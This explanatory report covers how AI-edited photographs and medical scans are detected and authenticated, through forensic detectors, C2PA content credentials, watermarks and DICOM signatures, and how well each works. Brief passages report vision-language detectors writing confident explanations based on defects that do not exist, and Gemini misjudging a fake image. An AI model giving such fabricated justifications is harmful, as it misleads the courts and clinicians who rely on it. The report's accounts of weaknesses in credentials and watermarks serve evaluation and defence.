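Some software looks for edits by comparing the noise in different parts of an image. If the noise is Gaussian and independent between pixels, the standard error of the estimated noise level is 1.1% for a patch of 64 by 64 pixels but 8.8% for one of 8 by 8, so noise is harder to measure accurately in a small lesion. Genuine photographs can also have uneven noise, since a phone may smooth the sky and sharpen a face in the same picture.

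Generators leave traces of their own. A latent model produces a small array that a decoder enlarges into an image, and the enlargement tends to leave faint patterns that repeat at regular intervals. A Fourier transform shows these patterns as too much or too little detail at particular fine scales. Many detectors of fully synthetic images rely on such traces, which differ between generators.

Most current tools combine several of these ideas. Researchers train a network on thousands of altered pictures and masks showing what changed, and the network outputs a map that scores every pixel for signs of editing. CAT-Net focuses on compression traces, TruFor combines the visible picture with a learned noise fingerprint, and MMFusion merges several kinds of trace. The drawback is that training determines which traces the network uses, so its users may not know what it responds to.

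### How researchers score a detector

Most papers report the AUC for detection. It is calculated the same way as for human readers, but from the software's suspicion scores, so guessing still gives 0.5. To use a detector, someone must also choose a threshold, and the software flags any image that scores above it. The false positive rate is the share of genuine images that are flagged. Lowering the threshold catches more forgeries but raises the false positive rate, and the AUC alone does not show how many false alarms a given user will get.

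For localisation, researchers compare the marked region $P$ with the truly altered region $T$. The overlap score, called intersection over union (IoU), is

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|P \cap T|}{|P \cup T|}$$

where the bars mean the number of pixels. Take the object of 64 by 64 pixels in a 512 by 512 picture. If a program marks a square of the right size but 32 pixels too far to the right, 2,048 pixels belong to both squares and 6,144 to at least one, so the IoU is 0.33. Some papers report the F1 score instead, which is twice the overlap divided by the sum of the two areas. Here it is 0.5.

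A program that marked nothing would still classify 98.4% of the pixels in that picture correctly, but its IoU would be 0. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LocateEdit-Bench*, warn that pixel accuracy and pixel AUC mostly reflect the untouched background. One network they tested had a pixel accuracy of 94% but an IoU of only 60%. *Can Vision-Language Models Reason about AI Edits in Images?* (2026) combines detection accuracy and overlap into a single score, so a method cannot rank high by doing well on only one of them.

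### Small edits and re-encoded pictures

A detector built for fully synthetic images gives one score to the whole picture. A simple one might divide the picture into 64 equal patches, score each generated patch 1 and each genuine patch 0, and average the scores. A fully synthetic image would then score 1, but a photograph with one generated patch would score 0.016, far below any sensible threshold. Real detectors combine evidence in more complicated ways, but many also shrink the picture first, which can weaken traces of the edit, or crop it, which can remove the edited part.

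Mareen, Karageorgiou and colleagues (2026) made the largest set of comparisons in *TGIF2*, using three generations of inpainting model to produce 271,788 edited pictures from 3,124 photographs. They saved many of the edits in two versions. The "spliced" version is the original photograph with only the new region pasted in, as with the strict mask described earlier. The "fully regenerated" version is the decoder's entire output. They ran existing localisation networks on both versions and measured the average F1 score.

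| Network | Spliced | Fully regenerated |
|---|---|---|
| CAT-Net | 0.89 | 0.02 |
| TruFor | 0.75 | 0.14 |
| MMFusion | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| MMFusion, retrained on regenerated pictures | not reported | 0.74 |

Software can find the boundary of a spliced patch because the surrounding pixels still have the camera's noise and the compression history of the first save. Regenerating the whole image removes this contrast. *DiffusionPrint* (2026) explains that decoding it destroys the noise statistics that localisation depends on and shifts the frequency spectrum everywhere. An altered lesion and the untouched tissue beside it then have the same recent processing history.

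Whole-image detectors, by contrast, work better on fully regenerated pictures than on spliced ones. They fail so consistently on spliced pictures that Mareen and colleagues did not report those scores. On fully regenerated pictures, 11 of the 17 detectors they tested had an AUC above 0.8 for at least one of the two older Stable Diffusion models. The best, B-Free, reached 1.00 on object edits by both, but only 0.85 to 0.88 on object edits by the newer FLUX models. An examiner who doesn't know how a picture was edited therefore needs both kinds of tool. The MediaEval 2025 research challenge makes the same distinction, sorting its images into original, spliced and fully regenerated, according to *EDGER* (2026).

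Retraining raised MMFusion's score on regenerated pictures from 0.13 to 0.74, so some traces remain. But the retrained networks sometimes relied on the wrong features. Mareen and colleagues retrained TruFor on pictures in which the edit always replaced an object, then tested it on a photograph of a tennis player in which the edit had changed a rectangle of background, including a sign. The network marked the racket, which had not been edited, apparently because it had learned to pick out prominent objects. Adding edits in random positions to the training set reduced the problem. *COCO-Inpaint* (2025), a collection of 238,302 inpainted images, also varies its masks so that a network cannot succeed by recognising object shapes.

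More attractive edits were slightly easier to localise in the researchers' test set, although they had expected such edits to be harder to find. A claims handler or lawyer therefore cannot tell from a picture's quality how well the software will do on it.

### Edits by an unfamiliar editor

New editors appear every few months, so a detector will often be used on pictures from an editor that did not exist when its developers trained it. After Mareen and colleagues retrained the detector MMFusion only on object edits by FLUX models, it scored 0.76 to 0.89 on FLUX pictures but only 0.02 to 0.20 on Stable Diffusion pictures.

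Wu and colleagues found a similar fall with editors that follow written instructions. They made 231,000 edits with four such editors and trained eight networks to mark the changed object. When the training set included all four editors, the best network, the general-purpose SegFormer, averaged an IoU of 77.1%. All eight did substantially worse on editors missing from their training. Resaving the pictures once as JPEGs lowered every network's IoU by 2 to 8 points, and SegFormer's fell to 72.4%. A photograph that passes through a messaging app, a claims portal and an email may be recompressed several times and resized.

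Two features of the test probably make the networks look better than they are. It used only edited images, so it could not measure false alarms on genuine images. The researchers also drew the "true" masks with software that outlines objects, so a network that is good at outlining the most likely object would do well, as the tennis racket example suggests.

*Seeing the Edit* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 detection systems, without retraining them, on 1,950 edited and 1,950 genuine photographs. The editor, Google's Nano-Banana, saves pictures in a few fixed sizes and in a different format from most cameras, so a program could separate the two groups without examining any edit. To prevent this, the researchers resized and recompressed both groups in nearly the same way. None of the 12 systems had an AUC above 0.58.

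They then retrained three forensic networks on 10,000 edits. The networks' AUC rose to between 0.99 and 1.00 on Nano-Banana's edits, even for types of edit left out of the training. On the same kind of edits made with a different editor, Alibaba's Qwen-Image-Edit, the AUC ranged from 0.41 to 0.70, which is at best little better than guessing, and one network did worse than guessing.

To find out what the networks were responding to, the researchers made several versions of 630 edited pictures and processed them identically. In one version, they restored the original pixels in the edited region and kept the editor's output everywhere else, which undid the edit. In another, they pasted only the edited region into the original photograph. Both networks detected the version with the edit undone more reliably than the one that contained the edit. Retrained TruFor separated the first from the original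 photograph with an AUC of 0.82 and the second with 0.72, while another network, MVSS-Net, reached 0.985 and 0.92.

Such a detector mainly shows that a picture has passed through a particular editor, which does not establish that anyone changed the content. An image from the police employee in Auckland who asked only for a sharper guitar would score much the same as one from a fraudster who painted a dent on a car with the same tool. Mareen and colleagues also note that whole-image detectors can flag genuine pictures that a generative model has processed without changing what they show. In Nguyen's test, MVSS-Net separated the two groups perfectly but located the edits poorly, with an IoU of only 35% for its map.

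Detectors can also find implausible edits more easily than plausible ones. *Can You Find the Edit When Nothing Looks Wrong?* (2026) paired a plausible and an implausible edit of the same photograph, both made with the same editor. Across four editors, programs that locate edited regions did worse on the plausible edits. Fraudsters have good reason to make plausible edits, so a benchmark full of misplaced objects would overstate how well a program works on insurance claims.

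### Altered scans

Medical images need separate tests because several of the usual traces of editing are missing. Zingarini and colleagues, who built the M3Dsynth collection in 2023, ruled out methods based on camera processing and JPEG history because a CT scanner's sensors differ greatly from a phone's and CT scans do not normally undergo JPEG compression. They made 8,577 altered scans from 1,018 real ones, adding or enlarging a lung nodule in 6,238 and removing or shrinking one in 2,339.

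Researchers first tried a network that others had trained on synthetic pictures of ordinary subjects. Even when given the location to check, it was right between 44.5% and 52% of the time. After they retrained it on altered CT scans, it was right at least 91.6% of the time, even on forgeries from a generator it had not been trained on.

Zingarini and colleagues also tested programs that had to find the altered spot themselves. They set each program's threshold to flag 1% of genuine scans, because the vast majority of hospital scans are genuine. TruFor, the strongest program, caught more than 99% of the scans altered by the generator it had trained on and between 89% and almost 100% of those altered by the others. Its IoU fell from above 81% to between 54% and 75%, a much smaller fall than for photographs. One likely reason is that all three generators changed only a small cube of the scan,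 which left a boundary to find. They also used the same steps to rescale the cube and blend it in, and a forger with a different method would not leave the same traces.

General-purpose editors can now change a scan from a written request. In *MedForge*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) used ten of them to add lesions to 30,000 healthy images and remove lesions from 30,000 diseased ones, and included 30,000 genuine images for comparison. The images were chest X-rays, brain MRI scans and photographs of the retina. The researchers trained a program to mark a suspicious region, describe what is wrong there, and then give a verdict.

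In a test on 30,000 images, the program missed 140 of about 20,000 altered images and wrongly flagged 89 of about 10,000 genuine ones, an accuracy of 99.23%. It detected removed lesions almost exactly as often as added ones. This is the strongest argument for using software on scans, because radiologists in the CT-GAN experiment missed nearly every removal even after a warning.

The program was much worse at locating the edits than at detecting them. The overlap between its boxes and the altered areas, measured as intersection over union (IoU), averaged about 32%. The overlap exceeded one half for only 27% of the altered images the program caught. In training, Chen and colleagues rewarded the program for covering the altered area but did not penalise boxes that were too large. A radiologist would often get a box in roughly the right place that also included a good deal of healthy tissue.

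Accuracy dropped to 93.94% when the researchers left four of the ten editors out of the training. The test still included the six familiar editors, so the average hides part of the fall. The program caught about 94.5% of all altered images in this test. If it kept catching 99.2% of those from the six familiar editors, and each editor supplied a tenth of the forgeries, its rate for the four new ones was

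$$\frac{94.5 - 0.6 \times 99.2}{0.4} \approx 87\%$$

False alarms rose more sharply. The program now flagged 7.1% of genuine images, about eight times as many as before.

The detector was more than 90% accurate on four outside collections of synthetic or edited medical images. Two of them contained only fakes, so the researchers added genuine chest X-rays from another source. A program could do well on those two by recognizing which source an image came from, without detecting whether it was fake, so these results are weaker evidence than they look.

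Healthy retinas accounted for 55 of the 89 false alarms in the main test, and the program flagged 2.4% of all healthy retina photographs. Most patients at an eye-screening service are healthy, so its false positive rate would be higher than the test average. MedForge also has no CT scans, the type used in the best-known tampering experiments.

Many newer detectors explain their verdicts in words, which could help a doctor or a judge who would otherwise see only a number. But a fluent explanation can be wrong. In Nguyen's study, a model that wrote its reasons before its verdict had an AUC of 0.53, against 0.93 for one that gave only a verdict and a location. The researchers also removed the region that the model had cited as evidence and asked again. The verdict changed for 77% of edited pictures and for 68% of genuine pictures that the model had wrongly called edited. The false alarms were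 based on defects that did not exist, which the model described in the same terms as real ones. In Chen's experiments, a version of the program that had no training in locating the edit was just as accurate as the full version, but its explanations scored 54 out of 100 for quality instead of 90.

### What a flag is worth

False alarms can outnumber real finds when few images are altered, as they can when radiologists check every scan by eye. Suppose an insurer receives 10,000 images, of which 1% are altered, and its tool catches 90% of the altered ones and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It flags 90 of the 100 altered images and 495 of the 9,900 genuine ones, so only about 15% of the flagged images are altered. If the insurer rejected every flagged claim, it would turn away more than five honest customers for each dishonest one.

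Forensic scientists often express the strength of a result separately from how common the thing is, as a likelihood ratio:

$$\text{LR} = \frac{\text{chance of a flag if the image is altered}}{\text{chance of a flag if it is genuine}} = \frac{0.90}{0.05} = 18$$

A flag multiplies the odds that an image is altered by 18. Before the test the odds were 1 to 99, and afterwards they are 18 to 99, or a 15% chance, as before. If other evidence had already put the chance of alteration at 50%, the same flag would raise the odds to 18 to 1, or a 95% chance. The tool is therefore far more useful for checking a photograph that already looks suspicious than for screening all incoming mail. Of the 9,415 images the tool did not flag, 10 are altered, so a clean result lowers the chance of alteration from 1% to about 0.1%.

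The published error rates give very different likelihood ratios.

| Detector and test | Altered images caught | Genuine images flagged | Likelihood ratio | Share of flagged images that are altered, if 1% of all images are |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 90% | 5% | 18 | 15% |
| PIM, not retrained (Nguyen and colleagues) | 93.7% | 89.1% | 1.05 | 1% |
| TruFor, not retrained (Nguyen and colleagues) | 14.9% | 17.6% | 0.85 | 0.8% |
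| TruFor, retrained, same editor (Nguyen and colleagues) | 93.8% | 3.6% | 26 | 21% |
| MedForge program, familiar editors (Chen and colleagues) | 99.3% | 0.9% | 112 | 53% |
| MedForge program, four editors left out of training (Chen and colleagues) | 94.5% | 7.1% | 13 | 12% |

The forensic network PIM caught 93.7% of the edits but also flagged nearly nine in ten genuine photographs, so its flag was almost no evidence of editing. Before retraining, TruFor flagged genuine pictures slightly more often than edited ones. Even the best row depends on the assumption that 1% of images are altered. If a hospital archive had one altered scan in 1,000, only about 10% of the scans that the MedForge program flagged would be altered.

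Using these figures also requires knowing which row applies. In a real dispute, nobody may know which editor a forger used, or whether anyone used one, and the likelihood ratio for an unfamiliar editor could be anywhere from very useful to 1, which is no evidence either way. An expert who quotes a rate from a laboratory test assumes that the disputed picture resembles the pictures in that test.

### The Canadian court tool

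The Canadian Press' *Building tool to help courts spot AI-generated evidence is 'challenging'* (2026) describes a two-year Canadian project, then about halfway through, to build a free, open-source tool that helps courts tell real evidence from fake. Maura Grossman, a computer science professor at the University of Waterloo who also teaches law, co-directs the team. The tool runs several state-of-the-art algorithms, which vote on whether an item is AI-generated. Grossman has tried it twice in real-life situations, and both times the algorithms disagreed too much for the result to be useful.

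Taking a majority vote among detectors works well when their errors are independent. If three detectors are each right 90% of the time and err independently, the majority is right 97.2% of the time. But detectors trained on similar pictures tend to fail on the same ones, and the majority is then no more accurate than a single detector. Detectors that measure different things can also disagree while all of them work as designed. On a fully regenerated photograph, a whole-image detector may give a high score while a localisation network finds no boundary. On a spliced photograph, the whole-image detector may give a low score while the localisation network finds a boundary. Counting votes discards this pattern, which an examiner could use to work out what kind of edit to suspect.

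Grossman attributes part of the difficulty to how files change as people share them. Posting a picture on social media strips its metadata and compresses it, and each time someone forwards it by email the data may change again. By the time a lawsuit begins, perhaps three years later, the original is probably gone. Laboratory tests rarely reproduce these conditions. Grossman calls the task a "wicked technical problem" and says the team is now less confident that one tool will be the answer. When the project began, she also criticised existing commercial tools as too opaque and unreliable for courts.

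Chen and colleagues, who report some of the best scores, are more optimistic. They conclude that their detector's performance on unfamiliar material suggests it can be used against real-world forgery. Nguyen and colleagues retrained networks that scored almost perfectly on one editing program, but they conclude that detection does not yet carry over to others. Their test is harder because it separates the edit from the trace left by the editing program, and it is closer to the situation Grossman describes.

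Companies that make image generators have not promised courts a reliable way to detect fakes. In October 2026, OpenAI and Meta warned that AI deepfakes could challenge American courts, though IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026) notes that few cases had come to light. The same month, Google opened a public website that checks pictures for the hidden watermarks that a few companies' tools add. For *Google Launches New Website to Detect AI Fakes* (2026), Novak showed Google's Gemini chatbot a picture of President Trump, the Texas politician Ken Paxton and the McDonald's character Grimace on a golf course. The chatbot answered that someone had added Grimace to a real photograph of the two men, but the whole scene was AI-generated. Such an error could do more harm in court than no answer, because the correct claim that Grimace was fake makes the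 false claim that the rest was real more believable.

Sellers of forensic software have a commercial reason to stress what their products can do. Forensic Focus' *The Impact Of AI And Deepfakes On Digital Evidence Authentication* (2026) is an interview with the Austrian examiner Georg Jeitler that the software company Amped posted, and its introduction promotes the company's product, Amped Authenticate, for detecting manipulation. Yet one of the interview's questions is whether authentication is as simple as running a file through a detection tool. Grossman answers that it is not, and that whatever tool a court uses, somebody will have to testify about why they reached their conclusion.

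## What do content credentials, watermarks and signed scans prove?

Detection software infers an image's history from its pixels and is often wrong when the editing program is unfamiliar. The alternative is to record the history as it happens. A camera or editor can attach a signed statement of what it did to a picture, and an image generator can hide a mark in every picture it makes.

Content credentials are the leading form of signed record. They describe an image's provenance, meaning where it came from and what people or programs did to it. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that includes Adobe, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, publishes the standard, which any company may use royalty-free.

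### How a camera or editor builds a credential

A credential is a block of data, which engineers call a manifest, usually stored inside the image file. C2PA's *Content Credentials*, the technical specification, describes how a device makes one:

1. The device writes assertions, which are statements about the picture, such as the camera model or the fact that an editor cropped it.
2. It computes a hash of the file, leaving out the space reserved for the manifest, and records it as another assertion. This ties the statements to one particular file.
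3. It lists the assertions, with a hash of each, in a single record called the claim.
4. It signs the claim with a private key, a secret number that only the signer should hold.
5. It attaches a certificate, in which a certification authority vouches for the owner of the key.

A toy version of RSA, one of the signature methods the standard allows, shows what signing does. The signer publishes the numbers 33 and 3 and keeps the number 7 secret. To sign a hash of 4, the signer raises it to the secret power, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder:

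$$4^7 = 16{,}384 = 496 \times 33 + 16$$

The signature is 16. Anyone can check it by raising 16 to the public power of 3:

$$16^3 = 4{,}096 = 124 \times 33 + 4$$

The remainder is 4, which matches the hash. If someone edits the photograph and its hash becomes 5, the old signature no longer matches, and making a new one requires the secret number 7. Anyone could work out the 7 here because 33 is easy to factor into 3 × 11. The specification requires a number of at least 2,048 bits, or about 617 digits, in place of 33, and the method's security depends on how hard that number is to factor.

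A signature shows only that the holder of some key signed the claim. To identify the holder, a validator, the program that checks the signature, reads the certificate and looks for the authority behind it on a trust list. Anyone can make their own certificate, but a validator should report the signer of such a certificate as untrusted. C2PA ran an interim trust list until 1 January 2026, when it froze that list in favour of an official one, which it governs through a product certification programme.

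### One photograph from capture to screenshot

Suppose a driver photographs a dented car door with a phone that signs its pictures. The driver crops the photograph in an editor that supports the standard, then uses the editor's generative fill to lengthen the dent.

Cropping the photograph changes the file, so it no longer matches the hash in the phone's credential. The editor checks that credential, records the result and stores it with the old credential, which becomes an "ingredient" of a new one. The editor signs the new credential, which also records the crop and contains a hash of the cropped file. A later validator can check only the new hash against the file, because the file no longer contains the uncropped photograph. C2PA's guide to the system explains that, for the stage before the crop, viewers rely on the editor's record that the phone's credential was valid.

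The fill adds another layer in the same way, with a label that marks the action as the work of an AI system.

| Stage | What the file carries | What a validator reports |
|---|---|---|
| Capture | The phone's credential | A picture from this phone, unchanged since signing |
| Crop in a supporting editor | The editor's credential, with the phone's inside it | A cropped picture, and a note that the phone's credential was valid |
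| Crop in an editor that ignores credentials | The phone's credential, if it survives | A mismatch between the file and its hash |
| Generative fill in a supporting editor | A new credential that records the use of AI | A valid credential on a picture that AI has edited |
| Screenshot | Nothing | No credential |

The fill row is the easiest to misread because the credential is valid even though the dent is fake. The editing software accurately recorded what it did. A claims handler who looked only for a badge would accept the photograph, but opening the record would show that the driver had used AI. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), a study from Microsoft, recommends that sites that check credentials show where the picture was edited and, when possible, a thumbnail of the picture before the edit.

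### What valid, broken and missing credentials prove

A valid credential proves that the protected parts of the file have not changed since somebody signed it, and that the signer held a particular key. If the signer is also on the trust list, a recognised authority has vouched for them. The viewer must still decide whether to believe the signer's statements. The specification attributes to the signer only the assertions that the claim lists as "created", not those that the software "gathered" from elsewhere.

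A broken credential is weak evidence of tampering. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) notes that any recompression or format change invalidates the hash, even when the picture looks the same. Sending a photograph through a messaging app can do this. According to the specification, a validator also cannot tell whether a mismatch arose because the file changed or because the validator found the wrong manifest. An insurer that receives a broken credential has good reason to ask for the original file but little reason to accuse anyone.

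A missing credential proves almost nothing, because most cameras never add one and a screenshot removes it. The likelihood ratio, introduced above for detectors, makes this exact. Suppose that 2% of honest claim photographs reach an insurer with their credentials intact and that no forged ones do. A credential is then missing from every forgery and from 98% of genuine photographs:

$$\text{LR} = \frac{1}{0.98} \approx 1.02$$

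A missing credential currently does little to change the odds that a photograph is forged. If 90% of honest photographs carried credentials and no forgeries did, a missing credential would multiply those odds by 1 / 0.10 = 10, making it a strong warning sign. It would also cast suspicion on honest people with older phones. The World Privacy Forum, a research group, warns that the absence of C2PA data alone can lower trust in an image. C2PA itself answers "Maybe" when asked whether people should distrust pictures without credentials.

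### Signed pictures that mislead

A signing camera can produce a valid credential for a photograph of a screen. The Reddit user who photographed a blurred Moon on a monitor could have used one, and the credential would have correctly recorded that this camera took this picture. To address this, Sony's cameras for news organisations record distance measurements with the picture, so that a checker can tell a flat display from a scene with depth. This helps less when the real subject is flat, such as a medical bill or an X-ray film.

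*Signing Right Away* (2025) explains that signing software on an ordinary phone or computer cannot verify that the pixels it receives came from the camera's sensor, so it will sign fabricated pixels as readily as real ones. The paper proposes hardware that protects the picture from the time the sensor captures it until it is signed.

Anyone who obtains a leaked signing key can sign as its owner, and an authority that issues a certificate to the wrong person lets that person sign under someone else's identity. In either case the issuer can revoke the certificate, declaring it void, but this works only if the software that verifies signatures checks for revocations.

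Nikon had to use that remedy within weeks of adding signing to a camera. On 27 August 2025 it released firmware for the Z6III, which it described as its first product to support the signing service, aimed mainly at media organisations and creators. The photographer Adam Horshack soon got a Z6III to sign an AI-made image. Nikon confirmed a fault on 4 September and suspended the service the next day. PetaPixel's *Nikon Suspends C2PA Functionality on the Z6 III Due to Authentication Issue* (2025) reports that the suspension notice did not describe the problem. Later that month Nikon told registered users that it would stop issuing certificates, according to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025). Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed* reports that Nikon also confirmed it would revoke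 all the certificates it had already issued.

After Nikon revoked the certificate, other checking sites still accepted the falsified images, according to heise's *Photo news*. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026) dates the revocation to November 2025 and gives the results from two certified validators that checked Horshack's image months later. Adobe's tool reported the signature as valid and the other reported it as invalid, but neither indicated that the certificate had been revoked.

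C2PA makes the online check for revoked certificates optional, because the query can reveal to an observer which picture somebody is examining. Golaszewski and colleagues accept the privacy concern but think the solution is wrong. They would have validators download a full list of revoked certificates, which reveals less. C2PA does not allow camera and software makers to use such lists, because they can be long and slow to download.

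Under the specification, a signature remains valid if its certificate was valid when the signer used it. This rule works well when a key was stolen on a known date, but if a camera's signing feature was faulty from the day it appeared, forgeries signed before the certificate was revoked may still pass.

### Gaps in what the signature covers

Golaszewski and colleagues, mostly at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, also found that validators display some information that the signature doesn't protect. Google's Pixel 10 Pro phone leaves location data out of the hash so that people can delete it for privacy. The researchers changed the location in one photograph, and a certified validator displayed the false location without a warning. An investigator would therefore need other evidence, such as phone records, to check where a photograph was taken.

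The date can mislead too. A signer may send the signature to a time-stamping authority, which signs it together with the current time. The signed claim doesn't refer to that time-stamp, so somebody can remove it and attach another. An honest authority certifies only the current time, so the main danger is that an old photograph will look newer than it is. For example, a driver could make a photograph of old damage appear to have been taken after an insurance policy began.

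Golaszewski and colleagues conclude that nobody should yet rely on C2PA for legal evidence, journalism or financial disclosure. C2PA responds to such doubts by pointing to its certification programme, which it says holds products to its security requirements. The researchers object that the programme relies largely on companies' own reports and does not examine their code. They acknowledge that version 2.3 of the specification and the Pixel 10 Pro include some of their suggestions, but say that version 2.4, from April 2026, addressed none of their concerns.

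Young and colleagues at Microsoft, which co-founded C2PA, judge that a conventional offline camera cannot give high-confidence results, and that makers need to build a secure enclave, a protected area of the chip, into the device. From C2PA version 2.3, certificates can reflect how secure the signing device is, but the sites that check them still have to show the difference in a way people understand.

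A trusted credential is still useful to an insurer, because a claimant who uses a chatbot to add damage to a bumper photograph would also have to defeat the signature, which takes far more skill than the edit. A murder trial calls for more caution, because an opponent may have money, time and a strong motive.

### Watermarks in the pixels

A watermark is a signal hidden in the pixels that marks an image as AI-made. A screenshot usually copies it because it is part of the picture.

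A simple textbook version adds 1 to the brightness of half the pixels, chosen by a secret pattern, and subtracts 1 from the rest. To look for the mark, a detector multiplies each pixel by +1 or −1 according to the same pattern and averages the results. An unmarked picture gives an average near 0 and a marked one gives about 1. If the pixel values vary by about 20 steps, the uncertainty of the average over $n$ pixels is

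$$\frac{20}{\sqrt{n}}$$

For a picture of 512 by 512 pixels, the uncertainty is 0.04, and the mark is 25 times larger. For a patch of 64 by 64 pixels, the uncertainty is 0.31, and the mark is only about three times larger. For a patch of 16 by 16 pixels, the uncertainty is 1.25, which is larger than the mark and hides it.

Google DeepMind's SynthID is the best-known watermark for images. Its developers trained two neural networks together, one to add the mark and the other to find it, so that the mark would survive common changes such as compression and cropping. Any watermark is still harder to detect in a small area. The mark covers the whole frame when a program regenerates the whole photograph, but little of it is left to find when a strict mask confines the edit to a small lesion.

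A watermark shows that a picture passed through a generator, but not what changed. The altered still of Alex Pretti carried Google's watermark, although it began as a real video frame. The absence of a watermark is weak evidence that a picture is genuine, because many generators add none and a detector recognises only the marks it was built for.

Young and colleagues warn of "reversal" attacks, which make authentic pictures appear synthetic and synthetic ones appear authentic. They also warn that attackers can test their methods against a public detector, and recommend that companies put safeguards such as multiple watermarks in place before making a detector public.

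Their preferred design combines both methods by having the watermark carry a short identifier that leads to the signed record in an online store. A checker can then recover the credential after a screenshot has removed it. C2PA supports this under the name "durable" credentials. The checker still has to confirm that the record belongs to the picture, since the exact hash will no longer match. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026), a review of the field, adds that a disagreement between the picture and its signed history gives a reviewer a concrete reason to investigate.

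### Which products add marks

C2PA says that more than 6,000 members and affiliates have live applications of content credentials. This figure counts organisations, so it is little guide to how many everyday photographs still carry a record when somebody checks them. Support varies considerably between products.

| Product | What it adds |
|---|---|
| Leica M11-P camera, from 2023 | Credentials at capture |
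| Sony cameras for news organisations | Credentials at capture, with distance data |
| Canon EOS R1 and EOS R5 Mark II | Credentials at capture, for news organisations |
| Nikon Z6III | Credentials from August 2025; Nikon suspended the service that September |
| Google Pixel 10 phones | Credentials at capture |
| Samsung Galaxy S25 phones | Credentials on pictures edited with the phone's AI tools |
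| OpenAI's image models, from 2024 | Credentials on generated pictures |
| Adobe Firefly | Credentials on generated pictures |
| Google's Gemini image models | SynthID watermark, and credentials on some models from late 2025 |

Camera makers have mostly aimed at newsrooms. Canon began its service in Europe, the Middle East and Africa in May 2026, offering certificates, trusted time-stamps and a way to check a picture's history (Canon, 2026). Police photographers, hospitals and people making insurance claims were not the intended customers.

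Honest users of mainstream image generators get marked pictures, but a forger can choose a model that adds no mark, including many that anyone can download and run at home.

### Signed medical scans

Hospitals have had their own signature scheme for much longer. NEMA's *DICOM PS3.15 2026c* (2026), the security part of the DICOM standard, lets the technician or physician who approves an image sign it. A checker can later verify that the pixels are the ones that person saw. A companion scheme lets the scanner or other equipment sign an image when creating it.

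*Working with DICOM Digital Signatures*, documentation from the software vendor LEADTOOLS, explains that the signer chooses which parts of the file the signature covers. If the signature covers the pixels but not the patient's name, somebody could put a sick patient's name on a healthy person's scan and the signature would still be valid.

Whether a signature survives transit depends on which rules the hospital's systems follow. Under the basic rules, a system guards stored images against tampering and checks signatures where it can. When it sends an image on, it may have to remove signatures that harmless reformatting has broken and sign the image again, so the recipient then has to trust that system. Under the stricter NEMA rules for preserving every bit, the archive must forward the stored values exactly as it received them, so the original signature survives.

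The standard also still permits the hash functions MD5 and SHA-1. Researchers produced two different files with the same MD5 hash in 2004, and did the same for SHA-1 in 2017. An insider could use these methods to prepare two versions of a scan with the same hash, get one signed and substitute the other, but the methods don't let an intruder create a match for a scan that already exists.

Hospitals seem to use these signatures rarely, although good figures are scarce. *DICOM Part 15 Security and Medical Device Software*, by the consultancy Innolitics, notes that as of 2022 some major equipment still exchanged DICOM images without implementing the security part at all. A signature also gives no protection if the radiologist's viewing software doesn't check it.

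Tordjman and colleagues, who tested radiologists on generated X-rays for the 2026 *Radiology* study, propose that imaging equipment automatically attach a cryptographic signature to each image at capture, linked to the technologist operating the scanner. The equipment would also embed an invisible watermark containing ownership or identity data.

A digital signature on a scan would reveal the removal of nodules, which radiologists almost never notice, because any later change to the pixels would break the signature. It would not stop someone from scanning the wrong patient, and it would be absent from an ordinary picture file that a claimant emails to an insurer. A watermark could survive in that file, but unlike a signature it changes the pixels slightly, so a manufacturer would have to show that faint lesions remain visible.

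### Marking duties in European and Californian law

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required images generated or manipulated by AI to be marked since 2 August 2026, although an amendment that year gave generative systems already on the market a few extra months to comply. The marking methods must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as technically feasible. The article does not name a technology, but drafts of the European Commission's accompanying code of practice asked for both signed metadata and an invisible watermark. Companies that break the rule risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

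The exemption for standard editing leaves much enhancement unmarked. Another exemption covers systems that the law authorises for detecting, investigating or prosecuting crime. Such police software may therefore produce altered images without the mark that a consumer app would add, so a defence lawyer cannot take a missing mark as evidence that an image is unaltered.

California's AI Transparency Act took effect on the same day, after a 2025 amendment postponed it from January. It applies to generative systems with more than a million monthly users. As far as is technically feasible and reasonable, providers must put in each image a hidden disclosure of the company's name, the system and version, the time and a unique identifier. They must also offer a free tool for checking whether the system made or altered an image.

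The Californian amendment goes further than the European rule in one respect, because it also covers how genuine photographs are captured and shared. From January 2027, large platforms must show users the provenance data they find in files and must not knowingly strip it. From January 2028, makers of new cameras and phones must give owners the option of embedding provenance data at capture. If these duties take effect as planned, more genuine photographs will reach insurers and courts with a usable record, but forgers will still be able to use tools that comply with neither law.

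### Signatures that must last for decades

Medical records and criminal evidence can matter for decades, but signatures may fail much sooner. Golaszewski and colleagues describe an image from a pilot by Arizona's Secretary of State that passed verification in January 2025 and failed a year later, although the file had not changed. A signature without a trusted time-stamp becomes invalid when its certificate expires. The specification addresses this with time-stamps, which show that the signer used the certificate while it was valid.

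Cryptographic methods can also fail. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased AI models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms, but said that there was no immediate threat to the public and that the weaknesses do not affect the post-quantum standards of the US standards institute NIST, which use different mathematics. Both companies plan to move their own systems to those standards by mid-2027.

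Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, said he had been briefed and advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves was affected (Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). His advice is a precaution and does not confirm which algorithms are weak, but it covers every signature that version 2.2 of the C2PA specification allows, as well as DICOM's approval signature, which uses RSA. C2PA plans to support ML-DSA, one of NIST's new standards, once common software libraries do. The shortest ML-DSA signatures take 2,420 bytes, against 64 for a common elliptic-curve method, but the difference is negligible in a photograph.

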